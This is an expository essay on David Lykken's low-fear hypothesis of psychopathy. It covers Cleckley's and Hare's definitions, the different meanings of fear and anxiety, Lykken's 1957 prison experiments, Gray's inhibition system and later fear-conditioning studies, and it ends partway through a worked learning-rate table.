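# Lykken's low-fear hypothesis of psychopathy and the dispute over boldness

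## Psychopathy, fear and anxiety

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and poor restraint, though psychologists still dispute its boundaries. In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken proposed that some psychopaths are born with too little fear, so punishment fails to socialise them. Researchers call this the low-fear hypothesis. It bears on the old moral question of whether a person needs fear to care about others. Researchers have applied "psychopathy" to rather different groups of people and "fear" to at least four different things, so both terms need clarifying first.

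An invented example illustrates the kind of person Lykken wanted to explain. A thirty-year-old man is good at his job selling insurance. He is easy company, and nobody at the office has ever seen him flustered. One week he forges a customer's signature on a cheque for less than he earns in a day, and anyone who looked would notice the forgery. He loses the job, apologises so well that his employer drops the complaint, and within months does much the same at another firm. This time he goes to jail. He comes out cheerful, borrows money from his parents to start again, and spends it in a weekend. He then spends time in a psychiatric hospital, where the doctors find nothing wrong with his reasoning, and afterwards he forges another cheque. He can explain clearly, and with what looks like regret, why each of these acts was stupid. Yet the memory of his last punishment never seems to trouble him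 before the next offence.

### Cleckley's patients and Hare's checklist

The pattern comes from the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which he revised for decades, Cleckley described fifteen patients at length and gave sixteen criteria for recognising others. Some of the criteria describe the "mask", a healthy surface of charm, good intelligence, clear thinking and an absence of nervousness that hides a ruinous life. By an absence of nervousness, Cleckley meant unusual poise as well as freedom from neurotic symptoms. His patients stayed at ease in situations where most people would worry with good reason. Other criteria concern conduct, such as unreliability, antisocial acts with no adequate motive, and a failure to learn from experience. The rest describe a lack of remorse, an incapacity for love and a general shallowness of feeling.

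Cleckley's patients were seldom violent, and he did not think them especially cruel. They did harm mostly through irresponsibility, and for gains too small to tempt an ordinary thief. Cleckley thought all their emotions were too weak for good or bad experiences to guide their behavior. Lykken's hypothesis is narrower than Cleckley's account because it singles out fear.

The sixteen criteria had no standard scoring, so studies that used them were hard to compare. Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist who studied prisoners, turned them into a rating scale in 1980 and revised it in 1991 as the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2014), in *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed*, call it the most extensively validated measure of psychopathy. A trained rater interviews the prisoner, checks the answers against the files, and scores each of twenty items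 0, 1 or 2. The maximum is 40, and by convention a score of 30 or more makes someone a "psychopath". Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality*, report that most recent evidence counts against psychopathy being an all-or-none condition, so "psychopath" is best read as shorthand for a person with a high score.

The items fall into two factors. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits, including grandiosity, deceit, callousness and lack of guilt. Factor 2 covers an impulsive, irresponsible and antisocial lifestyle. Among offenders, the two correlate at about .5 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so many people score high on one and about average on the other.

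Hare developed the checklist among prisoners, starting from Cleckley's criteria and keeping the items that correlated with the rest. Cleckley's signs of good adjustment, including absence of nervousness, did not, so Hare dropped them. He also added several items about criminal and antisocial behaviour. Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*, note that the PCL-R contains no direct reference to low anxiety or fearlessness. Some researchers therefore doubt that either feature defines psychopathy, while others hold that the existing items capture both indirectly. The lack of a direct reference also led to the later dispute over boldness, the trait closest to fearlessness.

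Psychopathy is not an official diagnosis. The nearest one in the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, is antisocial personality disorder (ASPD), and the two overlap only partly. Berg and colleagues describe psychopathy as largely a matter of personality and ASPD as largely a matter of behaviour. The 1987 edition of the manual required repeated delinquent or irresponsible acts that began before the age of fifteen and persisted into adulthood, with theft, truancy, lying, financial irresponsibility and physical aggression among the criteria. Such criteria are attractive because clinicians can agree on them fairly easily. Lilienfeld (1992), in *The Association Between Antisocial Personality and Somatization Disorders*, described the view of critics who think that pursuing this agreement made the diagnosis less valid. They consider it too broad, because only some of the people who meet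 it have the traits Cleckley described, and also too narrow, because it misses psychopaths with too little recorded misconduct, such as those who behaved well as children.

This difference has misled people about fear. Adults with ASPD have a higher risk of anxiety disorders, including panic disorder. Frick, Lilienfeld and colleagues (1999) observed in *The Association between Anxiety and Psychopathy Dimensions in Children* that this is awkward for theories that start from a lack of fear or anxiety. Part of the explanation is that many people with ASPD are not psychopathic in Cleckley's sense, and the rest depends on what "fear" means.

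### Four things called fear

Gillespie and colleagues reserve the word "fear" for an aversive reaction to a specific, present threat, which in mammals leads to fighting, fleeing or freezing. A walker who nearly treads on a snake and leaps backwards is showing fear in this sense.

A patient in a dentist's waiting room is in a different state, called anticipatory anxiety. She feels apprehension and bodily arousal before a harm she expects. Like the leap away from the snake, this is an episode that ends when the situation does. Usage varies, and Gillespie and colleagues define anxiety as prolonged watchfulness for a threat that is not specific, which would exclude the dentist example.

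Trait anxiety, by contrast, is a lasting, general proneness to worry. Frick and colleagues describe it as distress at the sense that danger and bad consequences are coming and unavoidable. They treat it as part of a wider tendency to feel unpleasant emotions, including irritability and mistrust.

Fearfulness is also a lasting trait, but it differs from trait anxiety. It is a temperamental sensitivity to signs of impending danger, and it shows mainly in what a person holds back from doing. Personality researchers group it with self-restraint, whereas they group trait anxiety with unhappiness. Questionnaires measuring fearfulness and trait anxiety correlate only weakly, so a fearful person is not necessarily a worrier.

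A person can be high on one of these and low on another. A relaxed man might panic at snakes. He reacts intensely to that present danger, and may feel some anticipatory anxiety before walking through long grass. But he sleeps well and rarely worries, so his trait anxiety is low, and a single phobia does not make his temperament fearful. A woman might worry for most of the week about money and her health, yet spend her weekends parachuting. Her trait anxiety is high, but her fearfulness is low, since she jumps despite signs of danger that would stop most people. It is harder to say what she feels just before she jumps, because a pounding heart can accompany either dread or delight. She would presumably be terrified if the parachute failed to open.

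A researcher who used a questionnaire about worry to find low-fear people would choose the man and reject the woman, but would choose the woman if the questionnaire were about risky pursuits. Lykken's hypothesis is about people who are not held back by the prospect of harm. On that reading, the woman is the closer match because she parachutes, even though she worries.

Her combination may even be common among offenders. Frick and colleagues cited earlier researchers' suggestion that risk-takers bring stressful events on themselves. Arrests, debts, quarrels and broken marriages then distress them, so a fearless temperament could lead to a high anxiety score. In 1999 they acknowledged that the evidence for a lasting effect of this kind was not definitive. Still, this possibility means that an anxious offender does not automatically refute a low-fear theory.

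Frick and colleagues then tested whether fearfulness and trait anxiety relate differently to the parts of psychopathy. They studied 143 children aged six to thirteen, about three quarters of them boys, whose families had come to a university mental health clinic. Parents and teachers rated each child on callous-unemotional traits (little guilt, little empathy, shallow feeling) and on impulsive and antisocial behaviour, the childhood counterparts of the two PCL-R factors. The researchers used interviews and a parents' checklist to assess conduct problems and symptoms of anxiety. They measured fearlessness with twelve questions about thrills. In one, children chose between the view that riding fast on a skateboard is fun and the view that some skateboarders' stunts look scary.

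Fearlessness had practically no relation to trait anxiety. The three correlations were -.06, .04 and -.01, after adjustment for age, sex, intelligence and family background. Other parts of psychopathy differed in their relation to anxiety. Conduct problems went with more anxiety, at about .30 for symptoms of chronic worry, while callous-unemotional traits showed a slight negative relation of -.13, too small to distinguish from chance. Among children with similar levels of conduct problems, the figure for callous-unemotional traits moved to -.32, and with callousness held constant, the figure for conduct problems rose to .41. Both relations became stronger because callous children tend to have conduct problems as well, and the worry that accompanies those problems hides their relative calm. Even so, at every level of callousness, the children with more conduct problems had more symptoms of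 anxiety.

So people in a sample chosen for bad behaviour will look anxious, while those in a sample chosen for callousness will look calm if bad behaviour is held constant. This explains much of the contradiction in the older literature.

The result for fearlessness is much weaker. Fearlessness correlated with callous-unemotional traits at .12, and at .18 once conduct problems were held constant, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences between children. Frick and colleagues conceded that the link was weaker and less consistent than they had expected, and that they had used only one measure of fearlessness, in one clinic. An earlier study of adult prisoners had found the reverse, that thrill-seeking was more closely related to an antisocial way of life than to callousness. The source of the ratings probably matters too. Aggression and anxiety correlated at .64 when the same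 parent rated both on one checklist, and at about half that when the anxiety score came from interviews. The children's own answers about skateboards were compared with ratings by adults, so a shared rater could not have raised that correlation.

The split in trait anxiety, at least, also appears in adults. Gillespie and colleagues gave questionnaires to 285 students, most of them women. Each standard deviation increase in antisocial traits went with about 4.4 more points on the trait anxiety scale, and each standard deviation increase in egocentric traits went with about 2 fewer. The two traits were also related to anxiety in opposite directions in their sample of violent offenders. Among the students, unlike the children, egocentricity was the trait linked to lower anxiety, and callousness had no relation to trait anxiety.

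### What the instruments measure

Much of the evidence on the low-fear hypothesis comes from measurements of sweating and blinking. The nerves that ready the body for action also activate sweat glands in the palms and fingers, and damp skin conducts electricity better. An experimenter passes an imperceptible current between two electrodes on the fingers, and the measured conductance rises within a few seconds of anything that arouses the person. This brief rise, called the skin conductance response, shows roughly how much the person was aroused but not what kind of arousal it was, since a threat, a joke, a difficult sum and an attractive face can all produce it.

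The startle blink is a closer measure of fear than sweating is. A sudden burst of loud noise makes people blink, and electrodes below the eye record how hard the muscle contracts. Most people blink harder when they are under threat or looking at something unpleasant, and more weakly when they are looking at something they enjoy. The increase under threat is called startle potentiation. Because unpleasant and pleasant situations change the blink in opposite directions, it can distinguish dread from excitement, which sweating cannot. But the blink is a reflex that indicates how ready the body is to defend itself, and it does not directly measure what the person consciously feels.

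Questionnaires record what people believe about themselves. Gillespie and colleagues used one with separate sections for how people feel at the moment ("I feel tense") and in general ("I feel nervous and restless"). Only the second section measures a trait. Psychopathic people are known for lying and poor insight, which raises doubts about their answers. Lilienfeld and colleagues think this worry is overdone for research purposes, because self-reported psychopathy agrees reasonably well with observers' reports and high scorers admit to a fair number of unattractive traits.

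These instruments can disagree without any of them being wrong. The parachutist at the aircraft door might have wet palms, a weak startle blink because she is enjoying herself, a high score for worry and a low one for fearfulness, and all four results could be correct. When the measurements are taken also matters. Lilienfeld (1992) noted that most investigators had found low resting skin conductance in psychopaths, then reported the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger's caution that most of those psychopaths had been in prison for years and may have been fairly calm when tested, so the readings could reflect their circumstances as much as their temperament.

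Researchers distinguish primary psychopathy, a low-anxious form that matches Cleckley's patients, from secondary psychopathy, an anxious form. Lilienfeld and colleagues explain that the secondary form presumably stems from another condition, such as an anxiety or mood disorder. Lykken's claim concerns the primary form. He thought people with this form lacked fear, which a low score for worry does not establish by itself.

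## Lykken's hypothesis and his 1957 experiment

Lykken took up the problem in the early 1950s as a graduate student in clinical psychology at the University of Minnesota. He proposed that a child near the bottom of the normal range of inborn fearfulness would be hard to socialise, meaning hard to teach to keep the rules when nobody is watching. Threats would control him less, his conscience would be weaker, and he would have a carefree air. He need not be damaged in any way, since he would be at one end of a normal range, as a very short child is for height. In *A Professional Autobiography*, Lykken says he probably got the idea from Paul Meehl, who chaired the psychology department, and that Meehl had it from Stark Hathaway, another Minnesota psychologist.

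The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People differ from birth in how fearful they are. This is a claim about temperament.
2. Ordinary parents socialise their children largely by punishing them. This is a claim about upbringing.
3. Punishment restrains a person later only if the memory of it arouses fear. This is a claim about learning.
4. So a very fearless child with ordinary parents stays largely unsocialised.

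The hypothesis depends mostly on its claim about learning, which Kahler (1969), in *Anxiety and Choice Behavior in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Criminals*, breaks into two steps. Suppose a mother slaps her son for taking coins from her purse. First, the purse comes to arouse some of the fear that the slap did. Second, when the boy reaches for the purse days later, he feels uneasy and draws back his hand. His unease fades, and the relief rewards him for holding back. The first step hardly happens in a very fearless boy. He remembers the slap, but the memory does not make him uneasy, so leaving the purse alone brings him no relief.

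If fearfulness came mainly from experience, Lykken's claim about temperament would be false, and identical twins should be no more alike in fearfulness than fraternal twins. Lykken later spent years studying twins. The psychologist Don Fowles, who wrote the citation in the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998* (1998), reports that Lykken found substantial heritability in various bodily responses. Identical twins often had very similar responses, while fraternal twins showed almost no resemblance. Lykken inferred that some traits depend on a whole combination of genes, which identical twins share but other relatives rarely do. If fearlessness were such a trait, two timid parents could easily have a very fearless child. This evidence supports the claim about temperament only indirectly, because it concerns bodily responses rather than fearfulness itself.

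The claim about upbringing would fail if children learned the rules mainly through affection, praise or imitation, because a lack of fear would then do little to stop a child learning them. Grazyna Kochanska's later studies of how conscience develops are relevant to this claim. The claim about learning would fail if people with weak fear responses learned to avoid punishment as well as everyone else, or if pride or calculation restrained them as well as fear restrains others. The conclusion would be doubtful if very fearless children with ordinary parents turned out no worse than other children.

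The conclusion also leaves part of psychopathy unexplained. The premises concern keeping rules, so they could explain why a man forges cheques after going to jail for it, but they do not obviously explain why he cannot love anybody. Lykken expected a fearless temperament to also produce the other characteristics Cleckley described, but an unsocialised person could still be warm towards his friends. Frick and colleagues found a weak link between fearlessness and callousness in children, which suggests that this gap is real.

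### How Lykken chose his subjects

Lykken (1957) used the word "sociopath", which American psychiatrists of the 1950s had adopted in place of "psychopath". He treated sociopathic personality as a family of conditions that look alike but have different causes. Some sociopaths were "dissocial", which roughly meant that they had grown up with the wrong rules. Others were "neurotic", and their misconduct came from emotional conflict. His hypothesis applied only to a third type, the "primary" sociopath.

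Staff at three Minnesota prisons had already classified some inmates as psychopaths by rather vague clinical standards. Lykken had the staff rank all of these inmates by how well they fitted Cleckley's criteria. Those at the top formed the primary group, and those at the bottom formed the neurotic group, which Lykken later called secondary psychopaths. Fifteen normal people served as controls. To interest the prisoners, Lykken added a short "lie detector" test, whose results he never analysed.

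The neurotic sociopaths, like the primary sociopaths, were in prison, had criminal histories and habitually distrusted psychologists. A difference between the two groups is therefore harder to attribute to any of these factors than a difference between primary sociopaths and people outside prison would be.

### The three tests

Lykken needed a questionnaire that measured fearfulness, but existing anxiety scales, such as the widely used Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, mostly measured proneness to worry. He therefore wrote the Activity Preference Questionnaire, in which every item is a choice between two unpleasant things, one frightening and the other merely tedious or laborious. An invented example is a choice between making a speech to a hall full of strangers and spending the afternoon scrubbing greasy pans.

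When people rate how much they dislike public speaking, those who complain about everything will give high ratings, and those who like to seem tough will give low ones. Having them choose between two about equally unpleasant things avoids this problem, because neither habit affects which one they pick. If they regularly pick the frightening one, fear probably has little influence on their choices.

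Physical and social fear influenced the primary sociopaths' choices less than those of the other two groups. The neurotic sociopaths stood out for their high scores on the Taylor scale. The two scales thus picked out different people, though both were intended to measure anxiety. According to Fowles, low scores on Lykken's questionnaire, which asked about avoiding frightening things, were also more closely associated with weak skin responses to the threat of shock than Taylor scores were. The psychologist Auke Tellegen later adapted Lykken's items into the Harm Avoidance scale of a general personality questionnaire.

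In the conditioning test, Lykken recorded palm sweating while a buzzer warned of a painful electric shock. Most people begin to sweat at the buzzer alone after it has been paired with a shock a few times. The primary sociopaths responded to the buzzer more weakly than the neurotic sociopaths and the controls did. This result is the closest to the claim about learning, because the buzzer plays the same role as the purse in the example of the boy. Robert Hare and others later replicated it many times.

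The third test was a "mental maze", which Lykken built from pinball machine parts. A subject faced twenty choice points in a row, with four levers at each. The correct lever moved him on to the next point. The other three were errors, and one of them gave a painful shock. Lykken labelled the machine the "Minnesota Leadership Assessment Test" so that the prisoners would care about doing well.

Each subject could therefore learn both which lever was correct at each point and which wrong lever gave a shock. Both kinds of learning took memory and attention. Finding the correct lever brought progress, approval and self-respect, but a wrong lever without a shock earned no more credit than a wrong lever with one, so the only reason to prefer it was to avoid pain. A subject who ignored the shocks and guessed among the wrong levers would get a shock on about a third of his errors, while one who was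 learning to avoid them would get fewer.

The primary sociopaths learned the correct path as quickly as the controls, but they did not learn to avoid the errors punished with a shock as the controls did. If they had been dull, bored or uncooperative, they should have been slow at both. Their learning failed only where avoiding pain was the sole reward, as the hypothesis predicts. Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané obtained the same result with a mental maze in 1964.

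### How strong the evidence was

Lykken was unusually frank that a single confirmed prediction proves little in psychology, which is why he tested three. His theory predicted which group would score lower but not by how much, and a prediction of direction alone has an even chance of coming true if the theory is false. Three such predictions, if independent, would all come true by luck about one time in eight, and the chance that any one of them would also be statistically significant is a good deal lower.

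The three results were not independent, though, because the same prisoners took all three tests, so any peculiarity in how the staff had ranked them could push every result the same way. Staff who ranked inmates by Cleckley's criteria were partly ranking them by calmness and failure to learn from experience, which are close to what Lykken then measured. This makes the questionnaire result less surprising. It matters less for the other two results, since the prison psychologists could not have seen how a man's palms would react to a buzzer. Those two tests did at least show that the staff's impressions corresponded to something measurable.

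The groups were also small. With fifteen controls, a comparison group of twenty would have to differ from them by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a fairly large difference, to reach the usual threshold of significance. A study this size will miss modest differences and tends to overestimate those it detects.

The skin measurements are also hard to interpret. People differ in how much they sweat for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion. In the early 1950s there was no agreed way of recording sweating, and Lykken built his own sensor. He did not publish his method for removing such differences until 1966. It places each reading on a scale between the person's own lowest and highest levels. Weak sweating at the buzzer might also come from being good at damping fear, rather than from having little of it. Lykken later found that people and rats respond less to a shock when a tone comes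 before it, as if they could brace themselves, and Fowles notes that psychopaths seem to be good at this.

Another weakness is that shock was the only punishment in the maze. A man might ignore it because he does not fear pain, because he feels pain less than other people do, or because he is too intent on finding the right lever to care. An electric shock is also very different from a father's anger or the loss of a job. Arnett and Smith (1992) describe a 1970 study in which Frank Schmauk varied the penalty in a modified maze. Psychopathic subjects did badly when the penalty was shock or social disapproval, but not when they lost something they already had. If they were generally unable to fear punishment, they should have done badly with that penalty too.

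Richard Kahler's dissertation challenges the questionnaire more directly. He tested whether psychopathic prisoners would choose frightening tasks when they knew they would have to perform them. From a list of 52 unpleasant tasks he made five pairs, each containing one task that aroused anxiety and one that was tedious or onerous, matched for how unpleasant people found them. Twenty-five psychopathic inmates and 25 others at an Indiana reformatory chose one task from each pair. The two groups did not differ in their choices of task, in their choices between an immediate and a delayed shock, or on Lykken's questionnaire.

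Kahler concluded that his two groups did not differ in how readily they became anxious, though he doubted both his selection of prisoners and his measures of anxiety. He had chosen his psychopaths using staff nominations based on Cleckley's criteria and his own reading of their records, much as Lykken had relied on clinical judgement. If that method selects fearless men in Minnesota and ordinary ones in Indiana, results that depend on it are fragile. Kahler's study is a reason to doubt the questionnaire result, but it counts for much less against the maze result because five choices per man are a crude measure.

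### The behavioural inhibition system

Lykken's hypothesis began as a claim about temperament and did not specify a part of the brain. The British psychologist Jeffrey Gray supplied a brain basis for it. He drew on experiments on animal learning and on the effects of drugs that reduce anxiety, such as alcohol and barbiturates. He inferred that the brain has a behavioural inhibition system, which halts what an animal is doing when there are signs that punishment is coming or that an expected reward will not arrive. A second system, for approach, starts behaviour when there are signs of reward or of a way to escape harm. The two systems tend to suppress each other.

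Fowles applied this scheme to psychopathy in 1980. He proposed that palm sweating reflects activity in the inhibition system and heart rate reflects activity in the approach system. *Arousal, Gray's theory of anxiety, and the etiology of psychopathy* (2024), a review of that work, explains that psychologists had previously thought of arousal as one general state, but different bodily measures of it did not agree well enough across people. If there are two systems, the measures need not agree. Fowles then proposed that psychopaths have a weak inhibition system and a normal approach system. According to Arnett and Smith (1997), he was trying to account for findings that psychopathic people's skin conductance rises less than other people's while they wait for something unpleasant, although they acquire a normal heart-rate response to the warning.

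This version makes more specific predictions than Lykken's. It separates passive avoidance, which means escaping harm by not doing something, such as not stealing a purse, from active avoidance, which means escaping harm by doing something, such as inventing an excuse before anyone discovers the theft. In Gray's scheme, only passive avoidance depends on the inhibition system. A psychopath should therefore be poor at resisting the theft but as good as anyone at inventing the excuse. He should also be slow to give up a behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

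The shocked levers in Lykken's maze tested passive avoidance, so Fowles could explain the 1957 result without adding anything to his account. The new version also narrowed the claim about fear, because Gray assigned the reaction to punishment itself to a separate system for fighting and fleeing. A man with a weak inhibition system may still leap back from a snake normally, but he lacks the apprehension beforehand.

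However, researchers inferred the brain system from behaviour, and they can read sweating as a sign of inhibition only when the situation contains a threat and little else. Levenson (1995) raised a different problem. If one weak system caused both crime and risk-taking, thrill-seekers should also commit more antisocial acts, but he found that they committed fewer after controlling for other traits.

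### Parents, psychopaths and heroes

Over the next decades, Lykken worked mostly on other subjects, including twins and lie detection. When he returned to psychopathy in *Antisocial Personalities* (Lykken, 1995), he used "psychopath" for rule-breakers with an unusual temperament, and "sociopath" for those of more or less normal temperament whose parents had failed to socialise them. The "primary sociopath" of 1957 therefore became a primary psychopath. Lykken also adopted Gray's two systems. He proposed that primary psychopaths had a weak inhibition system, while secondary psychopaths felt the pull of reward strongly enough to overwhelm ordinary restraints.

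The book's central idea is that the more difficult a child is, the more skill parents need to socialise them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 2 units of parental skill to socialise a timid child, 4 for an average one and 8 for a very fearless one. Typical parents have 5 units, so they succeed with everyone except the fearless child, who becomes a psychopath. Parents with only 3 units also fail with the average child, who becomes a sociopath. Parents with 9 units succeed even with the fearless child.

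Average children are far more common than very fearless ones, so a general decline in parenting would produce many sociopaths and few extra psychopaths. Lykken concluded that sociopaths commit most of the crime in countries like the United States. In traditional societies, he argued, the extended family and other members of the tribe help raise each child, and the only children who grow up to break the rules are those with the most resistant temperaments. He blamed the rise in American crime since the 1960s on the growing number of children raised without fathers, and he came to argue that the state should license parents. This part of the book has much weaker support than the laboratory work. Crime and fatherlessness rose together over thirty years, but one need not have caused the other, and much else changed in the United States in that time.

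The same reasoning led Lykken to his best-known claim, quoted in Intropsych's online textbook chapter *Antisocial Personality*, that "the hero and the psychopath are twigs from the same branch". He meant that they start with the same temperament and that upbringing takes them in different directions. If skilled parents can socialise a fearless child, that child grows into an adult who keeps the rules and is not afraid of danger, which is useful in a firefighter or an explorer. Real heroes may not be especially fearless, however. Levenson reported that a group of them scored near or below the norm for thrill-seeking.

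Fearlessness could be the root of psychopathy even though most fearless children do not become psychopaths. Suppose one child in ten is very fearless and one in a hundred grows up psychopathic. Even if every psychopath came from the fearless tenth, nine out of ten fearless children would not become psychopaths. Critics may object that most fearless children turn out otherwise, but this shows only that fearlessness is not enough by itself, and Lykken did not hold that it was. Fearlessness could still be necessary, or it could raise the risk.

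Lykken replied that upbringing decides the outcome. He pointed to antisocial teenagers who had grown into responsible adults. He and his colleagues in Minnesota also found several pairs of identical twins in which one twin had a diagnosis of antisocial personality and the other did not. Such twins have the same genes and presumably much the same inborn temperament, so something else must explain the difference. But twins who grew up in one home also had the same parents, so parental skill explains the difference no better than temperament does. Twins reared apart, or twins whose parents treated them very differently, would support Lykken's view better, but there were few cases.

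His reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because it can explain whether a fearless man is law-abiding or criminal by how skilful his parents must have been. Intropsych notes that Lykken was speculating and that data on the parents were lacking. To test the claim, a researcher would have to measure young children's temperament and their parents' skill, then wait to see how the children turned out. Lykken's account predicts that ordinary punishment would work well enough on fearful children but badly on fearless ones, who would do well only if their parents had found another way to influence them.

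## Conditioned fear, waiting for pain and learning from punishment

Lykken's claim about learning is the easiest part of his hypothesis to test in a laboratory. The hypothesis predicts that a psychopathic prisoner will stay fairly calm while waiting for a shock, be slow to fear a signal that comes before shocks, and be slow to stop behaviour that leads to them. Psychologists have tested these predictions since the 1960s. Most of the results support Lykken, but they leave it unclear whether psychopaths learn about danger slowly, mind it less, or are fully aware of it but show little physical response.

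### Waiting for a known shock

Robert Hare's early work, years before he wrote the checklist, concerned the wait for punishment. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026), a review of his influence, describes his idea as an unusually steep gradient of fear. Most people are a little afraid of a punishment that is still some way off, but Hare suspected that a psychopath is not afraid until it is imminent. A psychopath who forged a cheque might be scared when the police arrived a week later, but the thought of them would not have troubled him when he forged it.

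In an early test, Hare (1965) compared ten people who scored high on the Psychopathic Deviate scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, with ten who scored low. He told them that they would get a shock at the number 8, then measured their skin conductance as a rotating drum showed the numbers from 1 to 12 in order. Conductance rose as the 8 approached, but it rose earlier, faster and further in the low scorers.

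The questionnaire was a poor way to find psychopaths. Ogloff (1986), in *Electrodermal and Cardiovascular Activity in Psychopathy*, reports that Hare's later checklist correlated at only .35 with a score based partly on this scale. But the finding held when Hare improved the selection in later versions, choosing prisoners by how well they fitted Cleckley's description. He played them a recorded voice that counted down for 12 seconds to a 120-decibel blast of noise, which is close to painful. The psychopathic prisoners' palms stayed relatively dry until just before the blast. In the 1978 version, the difference appeared only between two extreme groups, men with high psychopathy ratings and poor scores on a socialisation questionnaire, and men with low ratings and good scores.

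In the 1978 experiment, however, the psychopathic men's heart rate rose by about 4 beats a minute, peaked about seven seconds before the noise, fell, and rose slightly again at the end. It rose more than the other prisoners' did. Hare had seen the same pattern in 1974, during a game in which a prisoner chose the strength of a shock for himself and for an opponent who could then retaliate. In a 1971 experiment, psychopathic men's heart rates had risen about as much as other participants' did. None of the three experiments found the weak heart-rate response that a general lack of arousal would predict.

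Fowles took this split between a faster heart and dry palms as a sign of two separate systems, but Hare thought that psychopaths cope unusually well. An older physiological theory held that a faster heart raises pressure in the carotid arteries in the neck, which reduces activity in the brain's cortex and helps a person shut out something unpleasant. On this view, the faster heart is the attempt to cope, and the dry palms show that it worked. Psychopaths would then be damping their fear rather than lacking it, but they would behave no better, because someone who blunts every punishment in advance learns little from it.

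Ogloff tested this on 32 inmates of a psychiatric prison in Saskatoon. He used a 30-second countdown, long enough to separate a reaction to the coming noise from a reaction to the voice starting to count. In one task the noise always came. In another the prisoner could prevent it by pressing a button at zero, so he had no need to brace for it. When the noise was unavoidable, the heart rates of prisoners with high checklist scores rose but they sweated little more, as in earlier studies. When they could prevent it, their heart rates rose little. Low scorers showed both a faster heart rate and more sweating in both tasks. Ogloff and Wong (1990), in *Electrodermal and Cardiovascular Evidence of a Coping Response in Psychopaths*, presented this as confirmation of Hare's idea.

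The evidence for coping is weaker than that suggests. When Ogloff divided the prisoners near the middle of their checklist scores, heart rate rose by an average of 3.9 beats a minute in the high scorers and 2.0 in the low scorers. When he divided them into three groups, the low scorers had the largest rise, at 4.7, against 3.0 for the high scorers. So the extra rise in psychopaths, which coping was supposed to explain, depended on how he grouped the prisoners. Across all the prisoners, heart rate also rose at least as much during a countdown that involved no noise, when they only had to press the button at the end. A faster heart rate may just mean that a man is getting ready to do something. The sweating result was more reliable, since it appeared with both groupings.

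Hare conceded in 1978 that the dry palms were hard to interpret, and they still are. Ogloff's prisoners rated the noise as about equally intense whatever their checklist scores, which counts against the idea that psychopaths just found it milder. But a man's palms might also stay dry because he is drowsy or bored rather than calm. Verona, Patrick and colleagues (2004) found that psychopathic prisoners also sweated less than others at pleasant sounds, so part of the difference may be a weak response to anything emotional. *Psychopathy and arousal* (1977), a review, argued that psychopaths' arousal is more changeable than other people's, and not simply lower. *The Prison Dynograph*, a critical history of Hare's recordings in a Canadian penitentiary, objects that researchers interpret such recordings through a theory they already hold, and that the recordings have helped to justify imprisoning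 people permanently. The objection about interpretation is fair where sweating is the only measure, and it is a reason for experiments that also record what people know and do.

### Learning which signal means pain

In a conditioning experiment, people have to learn when to expect the shock, whereas in a countdown experiment they know from the start. The usual design has two neutral signals, such as photographs of two faces, only one of which is ever followed by something unpleasant. Researchers subtract the response to the safe signal from the response to the dangerous one, which largely corrects for the fact that some people sweat more than others whatever the stimulus.

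Marsh (2013), in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, cites a 2002 experiment by Herta Flor and colleagues as evidence that psychopathy impairs this kind of learning. Flor's team used an unpleasant smell instead of a shock. This has the advantage that a man who prides himself on ignoring pain may still dislike the smell, but he may learn something closer to disgust than to fear.

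Some of the same researchers then ran the experiment in a brain scanner. *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* (Birbaumer, Veit and colleagues, 2005) compared ten psychopathic offenders, who were on bail or parole, with ten healthy men of similar age and education. The men saw faces, one of which was followed by painful pressure. The healthy men came to sweat more at that face and to rate it as more unpleasant. The offenders did neither, although they could report which face came before the pain and rated themselves as no less aroused by that face than the healthy men did.

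The scans showed a similar gap. In the healthy men, the dangerous face produced more activity than the safe one in several connected regions, including the amygdala, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and is important for learning what to fear. The offenders showed no significant activity in this circuit. *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* (2026), a review of imaging studies, adds that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, was missing especially in the second half of training, when people normally turn what they have learned into a response. With only ten men, though, even moderate activity may not reach statistical significance.

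In *Fear conditioning in psychopaths*, Rothemund and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment on eleven psychopathic offenders and eleven controls, using a painful electric shock. Again the offenders' skin responses did not differ between the two faces, so the earlier results were not specific to smells or pressure. However, both experiments compared offenders with healthy controls, and such groups probably differ in much besides psychopathy, including drinking, drug use and time in prison.

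Comparing offenders with each other avoids this problem. In *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy as a function of interpersonal and affective disturbances*, Veit, Konicar and colleagues (2013) did this with fourteen violent offenders. Those who scored higher on the affective part of the checklist, which covers callousness and lack of guilt, showed weaker conditioning. In a sample this small, only a correlation above about .53 is statistically significant, so the study probably overestimates the strength of the relation.

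### Slow learning, weak aversion and weak expression

A small skin response to the dangerous signal could come about in different ways, and a little arithmetic shows why short experiments cannot tell them apart. A standard rule for this kind of learning is:

V(next) = V + k(L − V)

V is how threatening the signal has become, and it starts at 0. L is the level at which V would settle, which depends on how much the person minds the shock. The learning rate, k, is the share of the gap between V and L that each shock closes.

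For a person with k = 0.3 and L = 1, the first shock raises V from 0 to 0.3. The second shock closes three tenths of the remaining gap of 0.7, which brings V to 0.51. After five shocks, V is 0.83. The table compares this person with a slow learner who minds the shock just as much, and with someone who learns at the same rate but minds the shock half as much.

| Value of V | After 1 shock | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
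|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person (k = 0.3, L = 1) | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner (k = 0.1, L = 1) | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Minds the shock half as much (k = 0.3, L = 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

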